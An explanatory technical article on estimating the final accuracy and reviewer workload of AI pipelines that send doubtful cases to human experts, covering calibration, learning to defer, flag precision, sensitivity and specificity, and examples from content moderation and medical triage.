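# Projecting the accuracy and workload of AI pipelines with expert review

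## How an AI pipeline with expert review works and what an accuracy projection claims

In an AI pipeline with expert review, a model decides most cases by itself and passes the rest to a human expert. This makes sense when expert time is scarce and the system can identify in advance the cases where the model makes most of its mistakes. Before launch, designers usually use past cases to estimate how accurate the whole system will be. The result is an accuracy projection, such as "if experts review 20% of cases, final accuracy will be 97%". Many projections assume that the expert gets every case right.

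The most familiar use is content moderation. Models catch obviously prohibited posts and moderators decide the ambiguous ones, a division of labour that *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes as now common online. In medical screening, software can clear the plainly normal scans and leave the rest to radiologists, much as *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proposed for chest X-rays. AI developers use language models to grade other models' output and pass the doubtful grades to human annotators. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review by staff, who make all the decisions, according to *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

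### One case from start to finish

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studies a pipeline for moderating online comments, such as those readers post under news articles. A model first estimates the probability p that a comment is toxic. The system then computes a review score, p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. It ranks all the comments by this score and sends a fixed share, starting from the top, to human moderators. Each comment gets a single final answer, which comes from a moderator if the comment was sent for review and from the model otherwise. For example, a comment with p = 0.55 scores 0.2475, almost the maximum of 0.25, so a moderator decides it. A comment with p = 0.02 scores about 0.02, so the model's answer, "not toxic", stands.

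The first comment is a *flagged case*, one that the system sends to a human expert. The second is an *accepted case*, where the AI's answer stands without human review. The *review share*, written α, is the fraction of all cases that the system flags.

Suppose a pipeline handles 1,000 comments at a review share of 20%, so moderators review 200 and the pipeline accepts the model's answers on the other 800. If 770 of those 800 answers are right, the model's *selective accuracy*, its accuracy on accepted cases only, is 96.25%. *Final accuracy* is the accuracy on accepted and reviewed cases together. If the moderators get all 200 right, 970 of the 1,000 final answers are right, which is the projected 97%. If they get 180 right, final accuracy is 95% with the same model.

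Evaluators measure accuracy against a *reference standard*, the source of the answers they treat as true. This might be a biopsy for a mammogram, but for a comment it is usually other people's judgement. Kivlichan and colleagues point out that the label can then depend on how each rater understands the comment or the guidelines.

Sometimes the reviewers supply the reference standard. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of a model that screens requests for early benefit payments, reports that the model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a randomised control sample. The comparison uses human decision makers' conclusions in each group. It can reasonably test whether the model beats random selection, but it cannot show how often the decision makers are wrong, because it treats their conclusions as correct.

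### Confidence, thresholds and calibration

A model's *confidence* is a number that expresses how likely its answer is to be right. When the comment model gives a 2% probability of toxicity, its confidence in "not toxic" is 98%. A language model can state a figure when the prompt asks for one. The *threshold* is the cut-off that separates accepted from flagged cases. Some designers fix the threshold and let the number of flagged cases vary from day to day. Kivlichan and colleagues fix the share of cases sent to review, because moderators' hours are limited, and that share determines the threshold. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, set two cut-offs on the probability itself. Cases below the lower one get an automatic "no", cases above the upper one get an automatic "yes", and humans review the cases in between.

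Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often answers are right, so that 90% of answers given at 90% confidence are correct. Models are often miscalibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared an old five-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one and found that the deeper network was more accurate but much too confident. Language models show a similar bias. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from several developers and found an average confidence of 88% but an accuracy of 79%. The gap was widest on hard questions. In the hardest version of a task about predicting age at death, average confidence was 34.2% and the probability of success was 9.6%. On easy questions, the models tended to be underconfident. This pattern is a problem for a pipeline because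 confidence most needs to drop on hard cases.

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to prove or disprove. Its mean stated chance of success was 0.617, but it resolved only about a tenth of them. Research mathematics is an extreme test, and selecting problems by the model's own confidence makes overconfidence more likely to show, but a pipeline selects the cases it accepts in the same way.

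Flagging depends on how confidence scores rank the cases, so it can still work when the scores are poorly calibrated. Halving every score makes the scores meaningless as probabilities but leaves the order of the cases, and therefore the least confident 20%, unchanged. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that a score used for rejection needs to rank cases coherently but need not be a true probability. Kivlichan and colleagues likewise found that traditional calibration measures did not correlate well with the combined system's performance. Calibration becomes critical when someone calculates the projection directly from the scores, taking an average confidence of 96% on accepted cases to mean 96% selective accuracy. Muric and Minton calculate it this way, which requires them to assume perfect calibration. Checking the model's answers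 against a reference standard removes the need for that assumption.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between kinds of error. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive cases (toxic comments, cancers, fraudulent claims) that a reader or a system calls positive. *Specificity* is the share of truly negative cases that it calls negative. If a fraction π of all cases is positive, then

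accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

When π is small, accuracy depends mostly on specificity. About 2.5% of the roughly two million news-site comments in Kivlichan and colleagues' data were toxic. A program that labelled every comment harmless would therefore be about 97.5% accurate, better than the 97% pipeline above, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. The same problem arises in screening for a rare disease, so an accuracy projection for a screening programme means little unless its designers give both sensitivity and specificity.

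### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer goes back to the 1950s. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters blurred by worn type and noisy equipment. One of his criteria for the best system was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the two rates.

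If every error carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection a fixed penalty c, answering a case with confidence p carries an average penalty of 1 − p. The machine should therefore answer only when p is at least 1 − c. With c = 0.1, it rejects every case below 90% confidence.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes two reasons to reject a case, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when it lies in a region where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, perhaps because the classes overlap there, and more training data may not help. A novel case, such as a reading from a broken sensor, is too unlike the training data. The distinction matters for expert review because some cases are ambiguous in themselves, and a comment of that kind remains ambiguous when a moderator reviews it.

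Costs are hard to state in practice. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of assigning a cost to an autopilot disengaging. Researchers on *selective prediction* therefore worked with rates instead. They either fix a tolerable error rate and accept as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases to accept and minimise the errors among them. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out both formulations. In this research, "coverage" is one minus the review share, and "selective risk" is one minus selective accuracy when each answer is simply right or wrong.

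Geifman and El-Yaniv gave a procedure for choosing the threshold so that the error rate on accepted cases stays under a target with a stated probability. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that classified about 93.5% of them correctly. Aiming for at most 1% error with 99.9% probability, they accepted the network's answers for about 79% of the photographs in a separate test set, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. No expert reviewed the remaining 21%, and the error rate excludes them.

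Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, took the expert's errors into account and called the approach *learning to defer*. Their model either predicts or passes the case to a decision-maker, and training minimises the errors of the two together. In their example, a melanoma detector does badly on non-pigmented melanomas. A confidence rule would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, deferring lowers the pipeline's accuracy. Madras and colleagues also proved that the older reject option is the special case in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for an infallible oracle. A constant loss just adds to the fixed penalty for deferring, so which cases the model passes depends only on its confidence.

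Mozannar and Sontag then derived a training method for the general rule, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. A perfect expert always meets that condition, so the rule would send every case to the expert if review were free and unlimited. The model decides some cases only because review has a cost or its capacity is limited.

Later research added the constraints of real workplaces. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) assigned fraud alerts to a simulated team of nine analysts, each with a cap on cases per period. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats expert review as a queue, in which feedback arrives only for cases that have been reviewed. The method itself also has a limit. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that the deferral rule must be calibrated finely enough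 to identify where the human is better than the model, which is impossible when the human relies on information the system cannot observe.

### What a projection takes for granted

Researchers who study learning to defer have largely stopped assuming that experts are always right when choosing which cases to hand over. The assumption is still used in projections. Kivlichan and colleagues call it a simplification but make it anyway, as do Muric and Minton. It is convenient because a designer who makes it needs no data on experts.

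Real experts' accuracy can vary over a day or even a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning, a difference of about 110 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy cases. Mou and colleagues also looked at people labelling CIFAR-10 photographs, a far easier job, and found nine who passed the attention checks but lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session. So even a measured expert error rate is an average over conditions that the live pipeline may not reproduce.

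Designers who measure expert accuracy often test experts working alone, so the projection assumes that experts behave the same way when an AI is involved. Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish delegation, where either the human or the machine decides, from assistance, where the human decides after seeing the model's output. The pipeline is designed to delegate, but if the expert sees the AI's answer alongside a flagged case, the review becomes assistance. The expert may then follow that answer even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. DWP's checks on early benefit payments guard against this. According to DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), staff receive no risk rating, do not know that the model generated the referral, and get control-group cases mixed in with the high-risk ones.

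The projection also assumes that its sample is large enough. A figure of 97% is much less certain when it comes from 200 past cases than from 20,000. For this reason, Geifman and El-Yaniv give the probability that their error bound holds. They also checked the result on about 5,000 photographs that they had not used to set the threshold.

Their guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as the sample, which is rarely certain in a live system. Kivlichan and colleagues built their benchmark to violate this assumption. They trained models on Wikipedia discussion comments from 2004 to 2015, of which 9.6% were toxic, and tested them on news site comments from 2015 to 2017, of which about 2.5% were toxic. The news comments also covered other topics and contained more new words and disguised spellings. If the review share is fixed, a shift like this can change the accuracy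 in a projection such as "at 20% review, final accuracy will be 97%". If the threshold is fixed instead, the shift can also change the share of cases sent to review, leaving the pipeline with too many or too few reviewers.

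## Calculating the projected accuracy from a labelled sample

A projection starts from a sample of past cases whose right answers the designer already has. The sample should resemble the cases the pipeline will handle, and the model must not have trained on it, because models do better on cases they have already seen. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the AI on every case and record its answer and its review score.
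2. Rank the cases by review score, most doubtful first.
3. Flag the top share α, which is the share that experts will have time to review.
4. Count every flagged case as correct. This is the perfect-expert assumption.
5. Count the AI's errors among the remaining cases. Divide them by the total number of cases and subtract the result from one.

Ties can complicate the third step. A language model may assign the same 90% confidence to hundreds of cases, and the cut-off may fall among them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) chose at random among the tied cases in a test on tweets about disasters.

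Suppose the sample has 10,000 cases and the AI is right on 90% of them, so it makes 1,000 errors. At a review share of 20%, the system flags 2,000 cases, and 700 of these are AI errors. The other 300 errors are among the 8,000 accepted cases, which nobody reviews. The pipeline therefore ends with 9,700 right answers, a projected accuracy of 97%.

### Why only flagged errors raise accuracy

A shorter formula gives the same figure. *Flag precision*, written r, is the share of flagged cases in which the AI's answer was wrong. Here it is 700 out of 2,000, or 35%. Then

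projected accuracy = AI accuracy + α × r = 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.97.

This is because a final answer is right either when the AI was right, or when the AI was wrong and the system flagged the case, so that the perfect expert corrected it. No case belongs to both groups, so the projected accuracy is the sum of their shares. The first share is the AI's accuracy, and the second is the share of cases flagged, α, multiplied by the share of flagged cases that were errors, r. Kivlichan and colleagues derive this identity in their study of comment moderation, where they call r the "review efficiency".

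The AI had already answered the other 1,300 flagged cases correctly. Reviewing them takes experts' time without improving accuracy, and a real expert might change some of the correct answers to wrong ones.

The identity also gives the projected accuracy for random flagging and for a perfect ranking. If the system flagged cases at random, r would equal the AI's overall error rate of 10%, and projected accuracy would be 92%. If the ranking were perfect, reviewing 1,000 cases would raise accuracy to 100%. In the example, review adds seven points. Reviewing 2,000 random cases would add two of them, and the ranking adds the other five.

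Ranking answers for review does not always beat choosing them at random. On tweets about a cyclone in Vanuatu, dela Cruz and colleagues found that the small language model Mistral 7B was 82% accurate alone and 84% accurate after a perfect reviewer corrected the 20% of answers it was least confident about. Reviewing a random 20% would have given about 85.6%. The identity can also be used to find mistakes in published figures. For an earthquake in Pakistan, dela Cruz and colleagues report that GPT-4o was 66% accurate alone and 87% accurate with 20% review. Reviewing 20% of answers can add at most 20 points, for a total of 86%, so the two figures cannot both be right for the same tweets.

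### Diminishing returns

A good ranking puts the outputs most likely to be wrong first, so each additional block of reviews finds fewer errors. The table extends the example to other review shares, using invented but typical figures.

| Review share | AI errors flagged | Flag precision | Selective accuracy | Projected accuracy | Errors found per 100 extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | 90.0% | 90.0% | – |
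| 5% | 275 | 55.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 55 |
| 10% | 475 | 47.5% | 94.2% | 94.8% | 40 |
| 20% | 700 | 35.0% | 96.3% | 97.0% | 22.5 |
| 30% | 820 | 27.3% | 97.4% | 98.2% | 12 |
| 50% | 930 | 18.6% | 98.6% | 99.3% | 5.5 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 10.0% | – | 100% | 1.4 |

Flag precision is an average over all the flagged cases, so it doesn't show how few errors the last reviews find. At a review share of 30%, flag precision is still 27.3%, but the last 1,000 reviews found only 120 errors (12%). The last column is therefore more useful to a designer deciding whether to hire more reviewers.

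In real data, the error rate may not fall steadily as confidence rises. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports a test in which a model got 62 of 100 items right. Of the 50 answers with the highest confidence scores, 47 were right, and of the top 75, 53 were right. Reviewing the 25 least confident answers would therefore correct 16 errors, and reviewing the next 25 would correct 19. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, but it is a reason to calculate the whole curve rather than assume its shape.

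### Selective accuracy and final accuracy

A common mistake is to quote selective accuracy as if it were the accuracy of the whole pipeline. The two are related by

final accuracy = (1 − α) × selective accuracy + α × accuracy on flagged cases.

In the running example, selective accuracy is 7,700 out of 8,000, or 96.25%, and projected accuracy is 97%. Using selective accuracy as the projected accuracy seems cautious here only because the projection assumes that the experts get every flagged case right. Flagged cases tend to be hard, and if the experts get fewer than 96.25% of them right, final accuracy is lower than selective accuracy.

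The gap is wider when the review share is large. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, selective accuracy on the more confident half of the answers is 94%. If nobody reviews the other half, final accuracy is 62%. Perfect reviewers would raise it to 97%, and reviewers who were right 80% of the time would raise it to 87%.

Medical studies often report selective accuracy, and a reader can convert it. Mahin and Li (2026), in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, trained a model to recommend for or against a biopsy from an image of the lesion and the patient's age, sex and lesion site. They ranked 10,010 cases by the model's uncertainty and simulated sending the most uncertain ones to a dermatologist. With no referral, accuracy was 92.4%. It was 95.1% on the remaining 90% of cases after a tenth had gone to the specialist, and 98.2% on the remaining 80% after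 a fifth had gone. No dermatologist judged the referred cases in the simulation, so the last two figures are selective accuracies. With a perfect dermatologist, the projections are

10% referral: 0.90 × 95.1% + 10% = 95.6%

20% referral: 0.80 × 98.2% + 20% = 98.6%.

The identity then gives a flag precision of about 32% at the first level and 31% at the second. The model made 761 errors. Around 320 were in the most uncertain tenth of cases and almost 300 in the next tenth, which left about 144 among the accepted cases. The second tenth contained nearly as many errors as the first, so it would be worth knowing the effect of a referral share of 30%.

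The reference standard also favours the dermatologist in this conversion. Mahin and Li took the malignant labels from laboratory examination of tissue but the benign labels mostly from expert consensus, so for benign lesions a "perfect" dermatologist is one who agrees with other experts.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the two error rates *selective risk* and *generalised risk*. Selective risk is one minus selective accuracy. In the running example, it is 300 errors out of 8,000 accepted cases, or 3.75%. Generalised risk divides the same 300 errors by all 10,000 cases, which gives 3%, or one minus the projected accuracy. A patient whose result the system has accepted needs selective risk, which is the chance that this result is wrong. Someone responsible for the whole service needs generalised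 risk. The choice also affects which confidence score looks best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores across six data sets by averaging the risk over all thresholds. On five of the six, the ranking changed substantially when they averaged generalised instead of selective risk.

### The metrics for content moderation

Kivlichan and colleagues introduced the projection to content moderation as a way to compare systems. They argued that a model's own accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work with moderators whose time is limited. They used a simulated perfect expert, which they call an "oracle", instead of real moderators.

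Their first metric, *oracle-model collaborative accuracy*, is the projected accuracy described above. They preferred a second one based on AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. To calculate the collaborative version, they tried every cut-off for calling a comment toxic, had the oracle correct the same flagged comments each time, and calculated the resulting sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The area under the curve through these points is the *collaborative AUROC*. They also calculated a version called AUPRC, which uses precision (the share of comments called toxic that are toxic) and sensitivity.

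Their benchmark, CoToMoD, contains about 200,000 of the Wikipedia comments and a million of the news comments. Kivlichan and colleagues tested versions of BERT, an early language model, on both sets. They combined five ways of estimating the model's uncertainty, such as averaging ten separately trained copies, with two training objectives, the standard one and focal loss, which gives less weight to easy harmless comments. They tested sending 0.1% to 20% of comments to review, and compared the usual method of choosing those with the highest toxicity score, p, with choosing those with the highest uncertainty score, p(1 − p).

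Choosing comments for review by uncertainty rather than toxicity improved collaborative AUROC on both sets of comments. On the Wikipedia comments, this switch helped more than any change of model at every review share. Kivlichan and colleagues report that it raised flag precision by more than 30 percentage points, collaborative AUROC by about 0.01 and collaborative AUPRC by about 0.05.

On Wikipedia, choosing comments by toxicity rather than uncertainty gave higher collaborative accuracy when the review share was above 10%. The models made more false alarms than misses, so a long list of high-scoring comments contained more errors than a list of uncertain ones. But such a list leaves the missed toxic comments until last, because those have low scores. On the news sites, where toxic comments were rarer, choosing by toxicity gave higher flag precision from a review share of only about 2%, though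 its collaborative AUROC was still worse.

Choosing a model meant trading off the two terms of the identity. One method, which averages repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, sometimes had the highest flag precision but never the best collaborative AUROC, because other models were better on their own at separating toxic from harmless comments. Focal loss made the uncertainty estimates slightly worse but the predictions better, and the combined system usually improved. On Wikipedia, focal loss raised accuracy as much as sending a tenth of all comments to the oracle did under standard training.

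### When one class is rare

Kivlichan and colleagues warned that collaborative accuracy can look too good when most comments are harmless, and their own results are an example. Plain BERT with standard training was 92.3% accurate on the Wikipedia comments and 96.3% on the news comments, so it seemed to do better on unfamiliar material, but its AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.780. None of the five models with standard training exceeded 96.7% accuracy on the news comments, while calling every comment harmless would have been 97.5% accurate.

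The remedy is to make the projection separately for each class. A perfect expert raises sensitivity only by correcting flagged *false negatives*, the positive cases that the AI called negative. Specificity rises only through flagged *false positives*, the negative cases it called positive. So

projected sensitivity = AI sensitivity + flagged false negatives ÷ all positive cases

projected specificity = AI specificity + flagged false positives ÷ all negative cases.

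Suppose 200 of the 10,000 cases in the running example are positive, and the AI's 1,000 errors consist of 80 false negatives and 920 false positives. The AI's sensitivity is then 60% and its specificity 90.6%. The table compares two rankings that each flag 2,000 cases, including 700 of the errors.

| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives flagged, out of 80 | 20 | 70 |
| False positives flagged, out of 920 | 680 | 630 |
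| Projected sensitivity | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| Projected specificity | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Projected accuracy | 97.0% | 97.0% |

With ranking A the pipeline misses 60 of the 200 positive cases, and with ranking B it misses 10. Ranking by toxicity score tends to produce results like ranking A's. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 83.8% for A and 96.0% for B, but reporting sensitivity and specificity separately is clearer because a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy have very different consequences.

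For the skin-lesion model, the calculation can only give a range. Alone, the model recognised 1,805 of the 1,954 lesions that needed a biopsy, a sensitivity of 92.4%, and cleared 7,444 of the 8,056 that did not, a specificity of 92.4%. At 20% referral about 144 errors remain, but Mahin and Li do not break them down by type. Projected sensitivity would be 92.6% if all of them were missed biopsies and 100% if none were. The true figure is probably nearer the top of this range, because Mahin and Li report that the model was much more uncertain when it was wrong, particularly when it missed a lesion. An exact figure would require a count of the missed lesions at each referral level.

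The projection also depends on the mix of classes in the sample. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, used news-site comments from the same archive as Kivlichan and colleagues but kept only those with at least ten annotators, which raised the toxic share from 7.9% to 38.5%. A designer with such a sample should weight the cases so that the toxic share matches live traffic, then choose the cut-off so that flagged cases make up a share α of the total weight. The live share itself depends on how comments are labelled. Villate-Castillo and colleagues counted 7.9% of the archive as toxic before filtering it, while Kivlichan and colleagues counted 2.5%, presumably because they turned the annotators' votes into labels differently.

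### Later uses of the metrics

Other researchers have adopted the projection, usually keeping its assumption that the expert is always right. *Plex* (2022) applied collaborative accuracy and AUROC to large vision and language models, using an oracle in place of human experts. For three sets of images, it reports collaborative AUROC at a review share of 0.5%. At that share, projected accuracy can exceed the model's own by at most half a percentage point.

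As originally defined, the collaborative AUROC measures how well the combined system separates toxic from harmless comments, so it depends on how good the underlying classifier is. Traub and colleagues criticise it for ignoring the classifier's quality, but they describe it as a measure of how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They also object that it only works when each answer is simply right or wrong, which is true under either definition.

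dela Cruz and colleagues use the name "effective accuracy" and a review share of 20%. Their results are a warning against comparing models by flag precision alone. On the Vanuatu tweets, review raised GPT-4o from 76% to 92%, a flag precision of about 80%. For GPT-4o mini, the smaller model, flag precision was only about 35%, but it rose from 87% to 94% and finished ahead. GPT-4o had more errors to find. No disaster manager checked any of the tweets, and dela Cruz and colleagues say that their estimates are probably too optimistic for this reason.

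Villate-Castillo and colleagues later changed what counts as a useful review. They measured a flag precision of 35% to 42% on toxic comments but thought the measure incomplete. If annotators were split over a comment and the model's label matched the majority's, the review counts as wasted under flag precision, although such a comment is a natural one to show a human. They therefore also measured how many of the disputed comments the system finds, and combined this with flag precision into a single score. That score cannot be used in the identity, because its two parts count different things.

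Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, express the projection as a cost, again counting every AI error sent to a moderator as caught. In their experiments, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error that gets through. At that ratio, reviews save more than they cost only if flag precision is above 64%, far higher than the 35% in the running example. Their formula instead breaks even at 32%, because it counts the benefit of catching an error twice, by adding a cost for each error that gets through and also subtracting a credit for each one caught.

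Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, ask whether a reviewer has the means to correct a flagged error. They assembled 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking the answers by risk of error sent about 142 wrong ones to review, for which the identity projects an accuracy of about 70%, up from 50%. But fixed rules could repair only about 43 of those answers from the evidence supplied. For instance, the rules could correct a wrong number if the right one was in the table, but not an overstated conclusion. If only these repairs count, accuracy is 56%. A second ranking favoured errors that looked both serious and easy to fix. It found about as many wrong answers, but the rules could repair about 102 of them, which gives an accuracy of 64%. A human reviewer might repair more than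 the rules allow, or withdraw a bad answer, so the 56% is not a forecast of real performance.

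## Deciding which cases to flag and estimating the work they create

A pipeline can flag a case because the model has low confidence in its answer, the case has a high risk score, or several models give different answers. Each signal tends to find different errors. Confidence is lowest near the cut-off between "yes" and "no", so a low-confidence flag can find errors on both sides of it. A high risk score picks out the cases the model is most likely to call positive, so the errors it finds are mostly false positives. Flagging by risk score suits a service where a person must confirm every serious positive answer, such as a refused benefit claim. It finds few of the cases the model has wrongly cleared, which came last in Kivlichan and colleagues' toxicity ranking.

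Flagging cases where answers disagree doesn't depend on the confidence a model reports, which helps when a language model reports 90% confidence in almost everything. One version asks one model the same question several times. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* uses the number of matching answers as the model's confidence. Another version compares answers from different models, in the hope that they make different mistakes.

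### Two thresholds

Muric and Minton show how to set the two thresholds of a low-confidence flag using only the model's scores. If p is the probability that a case is positive, the expected errors and the review load follow from three rules:

- An automatic "no", below the lower threshold, adds p to the expected false negatives.
- An automatic "yes", at or above the upper threshold, adds 1 − p to the expected false positives.
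- A case in between adds one review and no expected error, because Muric and Minton assume that reviewers are always right.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8, and five cases score 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95. The cases at 0.40 and 0.70 go to review. The first two cases add 0.20 expected false negatives and the last adds 0.05 expected false positives, for a total of 0.25 expected errors. With no review and a single cut-off at 0.5, the total would be 0.95, because the case at 0.40 would add 0.40 and the case at 0.70 would add 0.30.

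The gain from reviewing a case is therefore min(p, 1 − p), the chance that the automatic answer is wrong. It peaks at p = 0.5 and falls equally on both sides, so a team gets the highest accuracy from a fixed number of reviews by choosing the cases closest to 0.5. Kivlichan and colleagues use the score p(1 − p), which ranks cases in the same order.

Muric and Minton's objective counts only expected true positives, so a system could maximise it without any review by calling every case positive. An objective for accuracy needs to count true negatives as well, as their footnote suggests.

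### Why the review zone moves when the target is F1

Many teams that look for rare positives use the *F1 score* instead of accuracy, because it ignores true negatives:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The bottom of the fraction equals the number of cases called positive plus the number that really are positive. Calling one more case positive adds 2p to the expected top and 1 to the bottom, which raises F1 only if 2p is greater than F1. The best cut-off is therefore half the best achievable F1. If that is 0.7, the cut-off is 0.35, and the most doubtful cases are those near 0.35.

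The zone also becomes lopsided, because correcting a false negative removes an error and adds a true positive, while correcting a false positive only removes an error. For a single case among many, the expected gain in F1 from review is proportional to (2 − F1) × p if the automatic answer is "no" and to F1 × (1 − p) if it is "yes". At an F1 of 0.7, reviewing a case at 0.2 improves F1 nearly twice as much as reviewing one at 0.8 (0.26 against 0.14), although both reviews improve accuracy equally.

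Muric and Minton tested their method on simulated batches of 10,000 cases, trying 900 pairs of thresholds. In the main simulation, half the scores clustered near 0, averaging about 0.12, and half near 1, averaging about 0.88. Reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 of about 0.93 at best. The same distribution implies an F1 of about 0.88 with no review and 0.96 with 40% reviewed, so the first 20% of reviews adds about five points and the next 20% about three.

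They also tried batches with most scores near 1 and batches with most scores near 0. Those with scores near 1 needed much less review to reach a high F1, because F1 tends to be higher when positives are common. They attribute the difference to more confident predictions, but the two sets of scores are mirror images, so the model is equally confident in both and would have the same accuracy at a given review share.

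They applied the method to their own record-matching system and calculated an F1 above 0.985 with under 3% of pairs sent to review. They had no correct answers to check this against, so the figure depends entirely on the model's calibration, which they recommend checking first. They leave reviewer errors to future work.

### The curve of accuracy against cases delegated

A designer who has labelled cases can plot the trade-off between expert workload and accuracy directly. *Expert load matters* (Sangalli, Erdil and Konukoglu, 2023) plots selective accuracy, which is accuracy on the cases left to the model, against the share of cases delegated to experts. Others had used similar curves to evaluate industrial systems, but Sangalli and colleagues trained image classifiers to maximise the area under the curve. They illustrate why the area is informative with two models that each get three of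 five cases right and have the same calibration error. One model ranks its mistakes lower in confidence, so it needs less review.

A good curve starts high, at the model's own accuracy, and rises steeply. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare it with the curve for a perfect ranking, which flags every error before any right answer. If the AI's accuracy is a, the best possible selective accuracy at review share α is a ÷ (1 − α), up to a maximum of 100%. For the running example, with an AI accuracy of 90%, the comparison looks like this:

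| Review share | Selective accuracy | With a perfect ranking | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.4% | 94.7% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 94.2% | 100% | 5.8 |
| 20% | 96.3% | 100% | 3.8 |
| 30% | 97.4% | 100% | 2.6 |

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five causes: cases that nobody could predict from the available information, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, a small sample, and practical problems such as a shift in the data. Recalibrating the scores does little to close the gap because the usual methods rarely change how cases are ranked. Improving the ranking takes a better score, such as one that combines several models.

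The area under the curve is less useful for planning than the curve itself. It averages over every review share, including those that no team could staff, and it is higher for models that are accurate without any review. A team that can review 15% of its cases should compare models at that review share.

### Disagreement between models

*How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models are wrong when they agree. Four models extracted 22 facts from each of 91 articles about AI in brain imaging, and the researchers compared the answers with an expert reference. All four models gave the same answer on 45.6% of 1,994 items. Of these unanimous answers, 14.2% did not match the reference exactly. Many of the mismatches differed only in wording, but 4.7% of the unanimous answers were wrong in meaning.

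By these counts, if the pipeline accepts unanimous answers and perfect reviewers decide everything else, the review share is 54.4% and 43 errors in meaning remain. Projected accuracy is then 97.8%, or 93.5% if scored by exact match. Accepting answers on which at least three models agree would cut the review share to 37.8%, but about 133 errors in meaning would remain, lowering projected accuracy from 97.8% to 93.3%.

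Agreement among the models was a much weaker sign of accuracy on hard questions. Sanlier and colleagues had sorted the 22 facts by difficulty in advance. Unanimous answers matched the reference exactly 96.6% of the time for the easiest group, 73.2% for the middle group and 38.1% for the hardest, though the last figure rests on only 21 items. A pipeline could reasonably accept unanimous answers to the easy questions and send the rest to reviewers. The reviewers would often find the right answer among the candidates, since at least one model was right in meaning 96.2% of the time when all four differed.

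A second model can also judge answers that already exist. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked 275 items in a data set of English sentences translated into logical formulas and found that 42.5% of the formulas were wrong. They then had a language model rate each formula as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and simulated a perfect annotator who reviewed the uncertain ones first, then those rated incorrect, and finally those rated correct. Accuracy reached 90% after the annotator had reviewed 20% of the items, compared with 76% in random order.

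The ranking can explain only part of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy started at 57.5%, and reviewing 20% of items can add at most 20 points. At least 12.5 points of the gain must have come from the model, which rewrote its low-confidence formulas before the annotator saw them.

### Errors that models share

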